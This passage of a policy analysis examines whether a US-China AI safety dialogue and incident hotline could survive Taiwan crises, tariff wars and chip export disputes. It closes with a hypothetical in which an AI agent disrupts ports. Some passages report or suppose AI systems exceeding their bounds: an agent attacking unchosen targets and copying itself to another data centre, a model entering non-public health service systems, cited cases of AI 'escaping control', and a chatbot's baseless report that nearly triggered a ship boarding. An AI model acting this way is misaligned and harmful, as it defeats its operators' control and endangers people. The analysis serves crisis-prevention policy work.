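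That remark came close to a change Beijing has long wanted. American presidents say they do not *support* independence for Taiwan, but Beijing wants them to say they *oppose* it, which would put the United States on China's side of the question. In Washington in September, Xi urged Trump to "maintain the correct position of opposing Taiwan independence", as if Trump already held it. The German Marshall Fund reports that Trump did not adopt the wording.

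By China's own account, Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence", as President Bill Clinton had said in Shanghai in 1998. So after three summits and a long delay to the arms package, Beijing had not obtained the new formula, at least in public. In Xinhua's English version, Xi warned the United States that day to "do the right thing", while ABC News's version was "keep doing the right thing". If the second is closer to what he meant, Xi was fairly content with the delay.

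According to Xinhua, Xi spoke about AI safety immediately before he warned Trump about Taiwan, but he did not make cooperation on one depend on the other. He had little need to while Trump was holding back the weapons for Taiwan, so the dialogue's survival so far is weak evidence of how it would fare if Trump released them.

### An arms sale, a visit, a blockade or an attack

Taiwan crises could vary greatly in size. The more likely ones would probably do the talks less harm, because Beijing has responded to such events before and has always returned to talks.

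The closest precedents for a decision to release the $14 billion arms package are the suspensions of military contacts in 2008 and 2010. The 2008 sale, which also included Patriot missiles, was worth $6.5 billion, according to Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, less than half the value of the package now waiting. If Beijing followed the old pattern, it would suspend military contacts for about five to eight months and leave economic talks alone. The obvious target would be the memorandum on crisis communication that the two militaries planned in September. The AI dialogue might continue uninterrupted, or might miss a session or two.

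Beijing could also punish companies. On 25 September 2025, the day Trump approved a deal on TikTok's future, China blacklisted three American firms for doing business with Taiwan's military. The two presidents still met in Busan the following month.

The delay could make Beijing's reaction worse. The German Marshall Fund argues that Beijing sees the delay as proof that it has a say in the timing of sales, and that the longer it believes this, the angrier it will be when a sale goes ahead. The Fund recommends moving quickly, beginning with a small part of the package. A US official told AFP in October that the chances of splitting the package "have gone way up". Older cases support splitting it. Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama saved up sales to Taiwan and announced them on a single day, and Beijing suspended military contacts both times. Smaller announcements would each give Beijing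 less reason to react, although there would be more of them.

The sale also poses a new risk, because eNCA reports that it could threaten the trade truce. If Beijing retaliated with rare earth export limits or tariffs, the economic forum would no longer protect the AI talks, since the dispute would be taking place in that same forum.

A trip to Taiwan by a speaker of the House of Representatives would be more dangerous to the AI talks than most arms sales. After such a visit in 2022, Beijing cut military contacts and also halted civilian cooperation on shared problems. An AI dialogue on the Geneva model would have been a natural candidate for suspension, since Washington wanted it and China could do without it. The halted exchanges took between three and 15 months to resume, depending on the subject.

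Presidents also have less control over visits. Trump can hold back weapons or discourage Taiwan's leaders from stopping in New York, but members of Congress decide for themselves where to travel. Taiwan's presidential election in January 2028 may give them a reason to go. Restarting talks after a serious quarrel has usually required a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents, so the length of a suspension would depend partly on how soon the next meeting was due.

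**A blockade**, in which Chinese ships and aircraft stopped merchant vessels from reaching Taiwan, would have no close precedent. China fired missiles into the waters around the island in 1995 and 1996, and again after Pelosi's visit, but those exercises lasted days or weeks. Relations recovered fairly quickly after the earlier crisis, and China's defence minister visited Washington before the end of 1996.

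If China blockaded Taiwan, the United States would be at least as likely as China to stop the talks. Beijing would already have shown its anger and might want to keep some meetings going to suggest that business was continuing as usual. Washington would be looking for ways to penalize China, and it broke off contacts in 1989 and 2001. Bessent's department would be preparing sanctions against the economy that He Lifeng manages, so the two could hardly meet to discuss model testing. A blockade that China lifted within days might lead to a break like the one in 2022. One that lasted for months would probably stop the AI dialogue until the blockade ended and for some time afterwards.

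A Chinese invasion or bombing campaign against Taiwan would almost certainly end the dialogue in its present form, even if American forces stayed out. Washington broke off its nuclear stability talks with Moscow when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, although the United States was not at war. If American forces did fight over Taiwan, each government would be using AI against the other's soldiers, and neither would tell the other how it tested its models.

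Some contact might continue for the narrower purpose of avoiding accidental clashes. The American and Russian militaries opened a telephone line for this within about a week of the invasion of Ukraine. Washington and Beijing would have a similar need during a war over Taiwan, particularly if an AI system did something its operators had not ordered. But a line would help only if someone answered it, and Chinese officials did not answer when the American ambassador called after the EP-3 collision.

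## Whether trade and chip disputes would end the talks

Disputes over tariffs and chips are much more frequent than crises over Taiwan. They can also affect the AI dialogue more directly, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng handle both trade and AI. A severe trade dispute could stop the two men from meeting. In a milder one, trade could take up all their meeting time, or one government could withhold cooperation on AI until it got what it wanted on chips. The trade talks have proved durable since 2025, but AI has been only a small part of them.

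### One channel for tariffs and AI

Bessent became the main American voice on AI partly because David Sacks, the White House's AI and cryptocurrency "czar", left that post. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) notes that Sacks moved to an advisory role in March 2026. The two countries' economic teams were already discussing AI before the May summit.

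There is a good argument that this arrangement protects the AI talks. In the Asia Society study *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium*, Kelly and Hirson identify two main cabinet-level channels between the governments. Secretary of State Marco Rubio deals with Foreign Minister Wang Yi, and Bessent deals with He. They consider active contact at this level necessary to keep the trade truce alive. If they are right, neither government can close the Bessent-He channel without endangering the truce, and a worsening trade dispute gives the two men more reason to meet. Bessent also has some personal credit at stake, because he called the New York meeting on trade and AI "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

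The counterargument is that trade will always come first in a trade channel. Trade already has more formal bodies than AI, which relies on two very busy men. In May the presidents set up a Board of Trade to manage trade in non-sensitive goods and a Board of Investment to handle investment questions, according to a law firm's summary (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Trade Deliverables from U.S.-China Summit*). The Board of Trade began operating in the week of the September summit (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). It held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and its working group on agriculture was due to meet soon afterwards (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

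The Shenzhen summit showed how easily AI talks can be postponed. Bessent said beforehand that "super intelligence" would be a focus of the American consultations there, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026), a report from a Hong Kong broadcaster. The Board of Trade met in November, but neither government has confirmed that the AI delegations did. Nobody has said that trade took AI's place, and the two presidents did discuss AI. Still, AI has no staff of its own, so officials who are short of time can easily postpone it.

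Bessent also doesn't control the American decisions most likely to anger Beijing, because the Commerce Department writes the chip rules. In November, days before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent, who leads the American side in the AI talks, complained in public that Commerce had been late to restrict chip exports to a company suspected of diverting them to China. He Lifeng may regard this push for tougher controls as normal politics, but it makes it harder for Bessent to present AI safety as separate from the contest over chips.

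The shared channel probably makes a formal suspension of the talks less likely but neglect more likely. That trade-off is reasonable if the main concern is a walkout, but the first AI dialogue ended because it was neglected.

### The escalation of 2025

The AI dialogue had already lapsed when the 2025 trade war began, so there were no AI sessions to interrupt, but the trade war does show how the trade channel performs under strain.

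Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to about 140 per cent at their peak, according to Brookings' *Three potential pathways for US-China relations under Trump*. China imposed its own tariffs and, in April, began to require licences for exports of several rare earths, metals that carmakers and the semiconductor industry need. Ganglani (2026) reports in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* that the resulting shortages threatened factory production in the United States and Europe. Kelly and Hirson write that key production lines shut down and that this forced Trump to negotiate.

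The two governments spent the summer of 2025 trying to de-escalate, with interruptions. In May, Washington warned companies worldwide that using chips from Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would violate American export controls. Beijing responded by tightening its rare earth licences. Washington also cut off exports to China of aircraft parts and ethane, which China's chemical industry uses.

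The most dangerous phase began at the end of September, when the Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule extended its export controls to affiliates of companies already on its blacklist. On 9 October Beijing announced much broader rare earth controls. The next day Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff and wrote that there seemed to be no reason for his planned meeting with Xi. The two leaders still met in Busan on 30 October.

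The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) sets out the trade truce between the US and China. Washington cut its fentanyl-related tariffs by ten percentage points, kept its separate "reciprocal" tariff at 10 per cent and suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year. Beijing suspended its October export controls and its retaliatory tariffs, and promised general licences for rare earths and several other minerals. It also agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies and to buy at least 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028.

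Most of the important concessions were suspensions, so each government could bring back the measures that had hurt the other. The White House nevertheless said the deal effectively eliminated China's rare earth controls. A year later, rare earth shipments were still far below their earlier level, according to the Reuters report *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (AsiaOne, 2026).

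The summit took place only twenty days after Trump threatened to cancel it. Negotiators kept working because talks were the quickest way to get rare earth shipments moving and tariffs down. An AI dialogue on its own would not create that pressure, because factories would not stop if specialists failed to compare their tests. Any protection the AI talks have comes from the trade talks, and they could lose it if AI came to look like an obstacle to a trade deal.

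### Why each side holds back

Brookings lists what each country needs from the other. The United States depends on China for rare earths and magnets, batteries, ingredients for medicines, and refined lithium and graphite. China depends on American software and advanced technology, aircraft engines and components, ethane and high-end machinery. If either leader cuts off one of these supplies, he can expect the other to do the same, and both economies will suffer. Kelly and Hirson call this "mutually assured supply chain disruption".

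This dependence deters extreme measures better than moderate ones. Kelly and Hirson expected both sides to keep adding technology controls during the truce, each testing how far it could go without provoking serious retaliation. The AI dialogue therefore has to survive repeated medium-sized disputes, any of which could grow if one government misjudged what the other would tolerate.

Both countries are also using the truce to become less dependent on each other. In October 2025 Bessent promised to reduce American reliance on Chinese rare earths within 18 to 24 months, or between April and October 2027. China's new five-year plan aims for self-reliance in chips, software and aerospace. Mining and refining projects often run late, so Bessent's dates may be optimistic. But a government that no longer feared the other's retaliation would have one less reason to protect the trade channel and the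 AI talks.

American politics could either hurt or help the talks. Kelly and Hirson thought fear of inflation before the November 2026 midterm elections would discourage Trump from raising tariffs, but those elections are now over. The Republicans lost ground in them, however, and George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that a deal on farm exports could help Trump in agricultural states. Trump said in Shenzhen that he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers".

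Chinese caution may slow the AI talks even while the truce holds. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat now at a Beijing think tank, told Reuters that China had learned to keep its side of a promise "step by step" rather than all at once. Holding back concessions gives Beijing leverage if Washington becomes tougher, according to AsiaOne. If Beijing treats the AI dialogue as a concession to Washington, it might ration meetings in the same way.

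### The test of November 2026

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule against remote access to AI chips. American law stops Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, from selling its best products to China, but a Chinese company could rent time on the same chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre and train its model over the internet. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, had complained that controls on physical exports did not cover this, and the House of Representatives had passed his bill to extend them.

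*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a new Commerce Department rule that requires data centre operators abroad to get a licence before offering large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients. Operators that serve Chinese companies must also identify the end users. Exporters need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Companies with sales already under way have 90 days, into February 2027, to obtain the licences.

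The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the rule, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, according to Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report. Bessent had Megaspeed in mind when he criticised Commerce. Trump then suggested that Lutnick may have delayed the restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, American hawks were right that good relations with Beijing can delay chip controls, although the trade truce is more likely to have caused the delay than the AI dialogue.

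Beijing reacted the next day. The foreign ministry said the rule ran counter to what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Xi then went to Shenzhen airport to greet Trump, which Ng says Xi had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The two presidents talked for an hour, including about AI. The Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chip controls, Nvidia, rare earths or the trade truce.

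This is evidence that a substantial chip restriction need not stop the presidents from meeting or discussing AI. Beijing let its ministries express anger but kept it out of Xi's published remarks. Shen says the Chinese see such American moves as "a natural part of the relationship", and their behaviour that week was consistent with that view.

But Xi had strong reasons to go ahead that were unrelated to AI. He was hosting the APEC summit and the first joint meeting of the Chinese, American and Russian presidents, and a quarrel with Trump could have spoiled both. Trump left for Asia on the day the rule came out. Beijing would have no such reasons to hold a session between AI specialists, and would lose little by cancelling it. Nobody has confirmed that the AI delegations met in November, so the episode is much better evidence of the presidents' willingness to talk about AI than of the dialogue's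 durability.

In the autumn of 2025, Washington also widened its export controls shortly before a summit, and Beijing retaliated within two weeks with the measure that nearly led to the summit's cancellation. But the 2025 Affiliates Rule hit many Chinese companies directly, while much of the work of complying with the 2026 rule falls on data centres in other countries. Beijing may also be waiting to retaliate. On 21 November AsiaOne still described retaliation as something Beijing had vowed to do, and Xi could use the Miami summit to trade restraint for something else.

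### The chips China may buy

Washington does allow some sales. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence. It is one generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remain under export controls. Shortly before Trump and Xi met in May, Washington cleared about ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, for up to 75,000 chips each. That would make roughly 750,000 in all. The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* describes the terms:

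- Nvidia may sell China no more than half the number of H200s it sells in the United States.
- A laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must check every shipment.
- Chinese buyers must certify that they will not put the chips to military use.
- The US government takes 25 per cent of the revenue.

By mid-May Nvidia had delivered none of the chips. In November Bessent was still describing a "paucity of orders", AsiaOne reports. Trump's explanation, given in May, was that the Chinese "want to develop their own" chips. Fudan University objects that this leaves out the American conditions. Because the chips must pass through the United States for testing, Chinese officials worry that someone could tamper with them or install a back door. They also dislike paying Washington a share of the cost of China's own computing infrastructure.

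Both explanations are probably right. Chinese suppliers accounted for more than 41 per cent of the AI accelerator chips shipped in China in 2025, and Beijing would rather help them grow than depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off. Bessent thinks the Chinese suppliers are "probably many years behind". Even so, Chinese buyers' reluctance suggests that access to second-tier American chips on American terms is no longer worth much to Beijing. Washington would win few concessions on AI safety by offering more of them.

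The sales are unpopular in Congress too. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called them "dangerous" in May. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for chip sales to China and requiring the Commerce Department to track chips after export. Another proposal would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. Even if Trump promises Xi that his own officials will go easy, Congress could still tighten the controls.

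### Copied models

The two governments also disagree over distillation, in which a developer puts a huge number of questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. Shortly before the May summit, the White House's science office issued a memorandum accusing foreign actors, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. It called for government agencies and AI companies to share intelligence and coordinate their defences. During the summit, Anthropic warned that distillation, together with gaps in the chip controls and computing power rented abroad, could reduce the American lead to a few months.

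Delegates will find it harder to keep this dispute out of the talks than to avoid chips. They can discuss a model's dangers without mentioning the hardware it runs on. But to stop criminals from using a frontier model to break into banks, a company has to know who its customers are and watch for suspicious patterns of use, and it would look for anyone copying its models in much the same way. The Chinese delegation could therefore see an American proposal for identifying dangerous users as a plan to shut out Chinese companies.

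Safety testing raises a similar problem. Testing a model and copying it both involve sending it large numbers of carefully chosen questions and studying the answers. An American company would therefore have good reason to hesitate if Chinese specialists asked for generous access to test its model. Negotiators could avoid this problem by comparing testing methods and letting each side test its own models, as several American supporters of the dialogue already recommend.

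More disputes of this kind are likely. AsiaOne reports that the administration is considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI models. Beijing would presumably see this as a first step towards driving Chinese models out of the American market. Unlike a tariff on toys, the rule would affect products that the AI delegations are supposed to discuss.

### Chips for safety

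In 2024 Washington rejected "chips for safety", the exchange of looser chip controls for Chinese safety promises. The best argument for reconsidering is that the Trump administration already uses chip controls, as Brookings observes, as "potential deal sweeteners" to win trade concessions. If Washington is going to relax a control anyway, it might as well get safety promises in return, which are more important than soybean orders.

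Under such a bargain, Washington might license chips for a Chinese laboratory on condition that the laboratory tested its models for dangerous abilities and published the results. It could release the chips in batches and stop if the testing stopped. China would then lose access to chips if it abandoned its commitments, whereas it would lose almost nothing by leaving the present dialogue.

Chinese analysts also argue that Washington can't expect a frank discussion of shared dangers while it tries to hold back China's whole industry. Fudan University calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. The argument has some force, since chips come up in nearly every Chinese account of what is wrong with AI diplomacy, including accounts of China's aims at Geneva.

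The objections are stronger. If the promise lapsed, Washington could refuse to supply more chips, but it couldn't recover those already running in Chinese data centres. The promise would also be hard to check, because a laboratory could publish tests of one model while keeping a more capable one to itself. More computing power would help Chinese developers build stronger models, so the exchange might increase the danger it was supposed to reduce. Rubio said in May that it would be "dumb" to sell America's best technology to a country that could copy it and overtake the United States.

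The H200 licences are the nearest thing to a trial of selling chips with conditions attached, and they have attracted few buyers. The conditions may not be the only reason, because China wants its own chip industry regardless. But Beijing resents American laboratories inspecting its hardware, so it is unlikely to welcome American supervision of its safety tests. Washington would probably have to offer newer chips or chipmaking equipment to interest Beijing, and Congress would resist those concessions most. Kelly and Hirson add that if Washington loosens its own controls, it will find it harder to persuade allies to keep theirs.

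Trading chips for safety commitments would also make the talks less durable. Under the present arrangement, Beijing could denounce the rule of 16 November and go on discussing AI. Had there been such a trade, Beijing could have called the same rule a breach and withdrawn its commitments. Chip policy changes several times a year, in response to scandals, smuggling cases and elections as well as to China's actions, so an agreement that depended on it would be constantly at risk.

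Less ambitious talks about chips are still possible. Fudan University expects staged technical consultations on specific issues, not a comprehensive relaxation of controls. Officials could deal with a complaint about back doors or a stalled licence in the trade talks, so the AI dialogue would not need to settle it. But Bessent and He would have to resist combining the two subjects when a deal was close.

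### What was left for Miami

The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. During Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments extended it by two months from its original end date of 10 November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *China, US agree to $38b tariff cut, AI dialogue during Xi visit* (2026). Trump and Xi left any further extension to their meeting at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The two governments also left unresolved the tariff cuts they had proposed in September. These would cover $30 billion of goods in each direction, including American farm products, wood and cosmetics, and Chinese toys, small appliances and decorations. The United States also has older demands. It wants China to make the farm purchases it promised and return rare earth shipments to normal. China is on course to buy the soybeans it promised for 2026 but has made only a fraction of its other promised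 farm purchases.

Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Ganglani that the main question is what conditions the two sides would set for extending the truce, and that they might negotiate right up to the January deadline. Kennedy also thinks the dispute has moved from tariffs to export controls. Trump may find tariffs harder to use than in 2025, partly because the Supreme Court struck down a core part of his tariff system. However, the two governments appear to have agreed in May on how to restore the duties on Chinese goods, according to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit*.

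If the truce lapsed, the greater danger would be the return of the export controls that both sides suspended in Busan, including the Affiliates Rule and China's broader rare earth restrictions. Bessent and He would have to meet urgently and would probably have little time for AI. The AI dialogue would most likely miss a session or two without either side announcing a suspension.

A longer break would probably require the presidents to fall out. In a scenario described by Brookings, Trump would decide that Xi was not delivering on trade, fentanyl or Ukraine, and would appoint officials who wanted to weaken China's economy. Bessent might then lose influence or leave, and the AI talks would lose their American sponsor. Brookings expects clear warnings first, because Trump tends to say in public what he thinks of foreign leaders. In November he told Xi that they would never have a problem as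 long as the two of them were in charge.

Shen, the former Chinese diplomat, expects the Miami summit to be about "stability and stability", and adds, "that's enough". Stability may well be enough for the trade truce, which needs only another extension. But the AI dialogue needs a new date, and the two governments could easily hold a smooth summit without setting one.

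## Whether the incident channel would work in a crisis

The United States and China already have several emergency lines, and in most crises Beijing has not answered them. That is a bad precedent for the incident channel. But the failures mostly involved telephone calls, and a written warning can be useful even if nobody replies.

### The lines that already exist

The two governments announced the Beijing-Washington hotline, a secure telephone link between their presidents, in April 1998. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) traces the negotiations to the Taiwan Strait confrontation of 1996. The Defense Telephone Link, which connects the two militaries, followed in February 2008 after years of negotiation. A caller must give 48 hours' notice to use it, according to Elmgren and Koh in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. In 2016 the governments added a hotline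 for cybercrime.

The best-known failure came in February 2023, after American forces shot down the Chinese surveillance balloon. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, over the Defense Telephone Link. American officials thought the two sides had set up the line for this sort of event, but Beijing refused the call. China's defence ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* warns that an AI hotline could go unused in the same way.

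Earlier attempts at crisis communication also failed. After the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, President Jiang Zemin refused to take President Clinton's call for several days. In 2001 China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador about the EP-3 collision. When a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone in 2016, its crew acknowledged radio requests to return it and then ignored them. During Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, neither Austin nor General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, could reach anyone.

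The Defense Telephone Link did work in the autumn of 2020, when Chinese commanders feared that Trump would start a military crisis before the election. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) quotes Milley's reported promise to his counterpart: "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time." Track 2 contacts had already told the Pentagon about these fears. Beijing took this call when it badly wanted to know what the Americans intended. In most of the other cases, Beijing was angry and Washington wanted to explain itself or ask for something. This is only one success, but it suggests that Beijing is more likely to answer if it needs the information.

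### Why Beijing stays silent

According to Freeman and McFarland, authority in the Chinese system is concentrated at the top, and junior officials who speak directly to a foreign government risk being accused of foreign influence. So nobody wants to talk until the leaders have agreed on a response, which can take days. They add that an early answer might commit China to an account of events that its leaders later reject.

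On 24 September, a New York Times reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun whether China had agreed to the emergency line that Bessent had announced. According to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, Guo referred the reporter to earlier statements and to the responsible department. Two days later, Beijing's summit list named the channel. Spokespeople are often careful about unfinished negotiations, but a duty officer would have even less freedom to improvise during an emergency.

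Beijing can also stay silent on purpose. Chinese strategists write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage, and a quick, reassuring call would ease the pressure on Washington. Beijing suspends talks for similar reasons. Many Chinese officials also see crisis lines as "seatbelts for speeders": they think American forces will take more risks near China if a call can smooth over any accident.

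That last objection applies much more to some AI incidents than to others. One of Ruhl's examples is an American autonomous system that malfunctions in the South China Sea. Washington would want to explain that the system's behaviour was unintended, but Beijing would mainly object to its presence there. Ruhl also describes a civilian AI from a third country that accumulates money on stock markets and tries to get into critical infrastructure. Beijing could discuss that incident without appearing to accept American patrols.

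A text line would remove part of the problem. Freeman and McFarland take up Ruhl's proposal for a written channel on which the recipient can confirm that a message has arrived without formally replying. The first American-Soviet hotline also carried text, which gave each side time to read carefully. Chinese engineers could act on a written warning even if their leaders didn't respond, whereas Beijing learns nothing from a phone call it refuses. But Washington would still need a substantive reply to some questions, such as whether an AI agent is China's.

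### What the governments still have to decide

*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classes the incident channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary arrangement to make rivals more transparent to each other. The channel has no means of enforcement or verification, so its usefulness in an emergency will depend largely on what the two sides have arranged beforehand.

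Ruhl published the forerunner of the current designs three weeks after the 2024 Geneva talks, drawing on the 1963 American-Soviet hotline and a 1971 agreement on warnings about nuclear accidents and planned missile launches. After the May 2026 summit, Elmgren and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), provisionally recommended a narrower, civilian channel. In September, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposed making notification part of a larger standing dialogue. Lucy Luo, now a visiting researcher at Carnegie, studied whether an AI hotline was feasible while at Pivotal Research, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Lucy Luo*.

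| Question | Ruhl | Elmgren and Koh | Godek and Elmgren | Settled in public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who staffs it? | A new line, or the existing hotlines | Diplomats supported by AI specialists in civilian agencies | Appointed representatives, with technical, industry and cybersecurity subgroups | No |
| What counts as an incident? | Dangerous behaviour by civilian or military AI, including a third country's | A sudden event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response | The dialogue would write shared definitions | No |
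| What does the sender disclose? | That a malfunction is unintended; perhaps also large training runs in advance | Technical facts, without intelligence or claims about who is to blame | The dialogue would set procedures | No |
| How fast must the other side respond? | Within minutes in the worst case | Faster than the Defense Telephone Link allows, with no stated deadline | The dialogue would set procedures | No |
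| What happens next? | The two sides try to contain the danger together | Neither side has an obligation to act | Consultation and a review of the incident | No |

In November, after the September agreement, Bessent said the channel would let either government quickly report a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). He did not define "serious", and Beijing has not published the same description.

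In May, Bessent and China's vice finance minister, Liao Min, were involved in discussions about a channel, according to Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit*. Washington was still waiting for Beijing to name a counterpart. A finance ministry is unlikely to have night staff who can interpret a runaway agent's records.

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models from the main American developers. China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Elmgren and Koh hope that technical staff there could receive a warning before it went up the political chain. Given the record since 1999, it is plausible that staff could read a message at that stage, but much less plausible that they could answer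 it. It would help if leaders authorised duty officers in advance to confirm receipt and pass technical details to the people who could use them.

Staff turnover is also a problem on the American side. Freeman and McFarland propose a non-partisan coordinator attached to the National Security Council who would stay on when administrations change.

If the threshold for reporting incidents is too low, messages about minor faults will bury the important ones. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business and technology site, cites a British organisation's count of 306 cases of AI escaping control in July 2026, about ten a day. Most were presumably too small to interest a foreign government. But a threshold that is too high may leave the channel unused for years, and nobody will know how to handle the first message.

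Elmgren and Koh's definition would exclude many worrying events. During an internal exercise in June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen individual patients' records. The event was alarming, but it needed no urgent, large-scale response and did not involve China.

A more dangerous case would also be hard to report. Huxiu recounts a CNN report that in spring 2026 an American military analyst used a chatbot to examine information about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. It produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the matter.

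Until the senior analyst intervened, the Americans thought they had intelligence about a weapons shipment, so they had no AI incident to report. Afterwards they called off the operation and had strong reason to keep quiet. A channel would have helped only if the boarding had begun, because Washington could then have admitted the mistake before China responded. Careful checking by the Americans was much more useful here than a hotline would have been. Huxiu notes that the New York talks came two days after CNN's report, but officials had been discussing a channel since May, so the timing is weak evidence that the near miss prompted it.

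A useful warning might have to include the addresses of the machines an AI agent is using and the software flaw it exploits. The recipient could use this information to protect its own systems, or exploit the flaw against others who had not fixed it. The sender could share the addresses immediately and withhold details of the flaw until a fix was available, but the warning would then be less useful to engineers trying to stop the agent.

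**Drills.** Elmgren and Koh want the two sides to keep the channel working through regular exchanges outside emergencies. A weekly test message would show whether anyone was on duty and whether both sides understood the translated terms. It would also make silence easier to interpret, because an unanswered warning would stand out if Beijing had confirmed every test that year. But Beijing could stop answering the tests to protest about something else.

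After a real incident, the two sides would need to compare their accounts of what happened. Godek and Elmgren propose making such reviews a regular part of the dialogue, modeled on a 1998 agreement on military safety at sea. The two countries have found the meetings under that agreement useful enough to restart them several times, but Beijing cancelled them after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

### A port stops working during a blockade exercise

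Suppose China is holding a large exercise around Taiwan to rehearse a blockade, and American warships are moving closer. A criminal group has used a Chinese open model, which anyone can download, to build an AI agent to extort money from ports. The agent runs on rented servers in the United States and has started attacking targets the group did not choose. Neither government knows any of this about the agent. Assume that both sides run the channel as a staffed text line and have authorised their duty officers to confirm receipt of messages.

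At 2 a.m. in Taipei and Beijing, the cranes stop at Kaohsiung, Taiwan's largest port. Officials in Taipei suspect the Chinese military, which has ships nearby and an obvious motive.

**3 a.m.** The agent also disrupts the port of Xiamen, on the Chinese coast opposite Taiwan. Local officials suspect the Americans or the Taiwanese. They do not announce the failure, because doing so would reveal a weakness during a military exercise.

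**At 4 a.m.**, an American cloud company finds that the attack on Kaohsiung is coming partly from machines it rents out in Virginia. Its engineers also recognise the Chinese model. Neither the machines' location nor the model's origin identifies the person who launched the agent.

Officials in Washington now have to decide whether to use the channel. If it covers incidents involving each government's own models, Washington could argue that Beijing should report this one, and Beijing could argue that it has no responsibility for a criminal using American machines. Elmgren and Koh would use other channels for clearly adversarial incidents that officials have attributed to a state, but nobody can yet say whether this is one. Under a better rule, whichever government first found part of the agent on machines in its own country would have to warn the other.

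**5 a.m.** Washington sends a short text saying that an agent is attacking port software, that part of the agent runs in the United States and that the American government did not launch it. The text lists the machines' addresses and says the company is disconnecting them. The duty officer in Beijing confirms receipt ten minutes later without commenting on the contents.

Even this brief exchange helps, because Washington knows that its message has arrived and engineers in Xiamen can block the addresses before their leaders decide whether to believe the Americans. If Washington had to use the Defense Telephone Link, it would still be waiting out most of the required 48 hours' notice.

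At 7 a.m., the company disconnects the machines, and the cranes at Xiamen start moving. Chinese engineers can see that the timing fits the American account. This is better evidence than Washington's assurance, but not conclusive, because an American attacker could also have switched the machines off.

**8 a.m.** The agent has copied itself to a data centre in another country, and Xiamen stops again. Chinese officers who distrusted the first message may now think Washington used it to gain time. Washington would have done better to say that it was disconnecting the machines it knew about and that there might be others. Washington sends a correction, and Beijing acknowledges that too.

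**9 a.m.** The government in Taipei is under pressure to name China publicly. Chinese ships have begun turning merchant vessels away from Kaohsiung, saying the port cannot unload them. To American commanders, this could look like the start of a real blockade.

Beijing could help most now by telling Washington that Xiamen has the same problem. That would give American officials a good reason to look for another culprit before they retaliated, though it would not rule out a Chinese operation, since Beijing could have disrupted its own port as cover. But the duty officer would probably need permission to disclose it, which would arrive at about 5 p.m. if the leadership took as long as the foreign ministry did in 2001.

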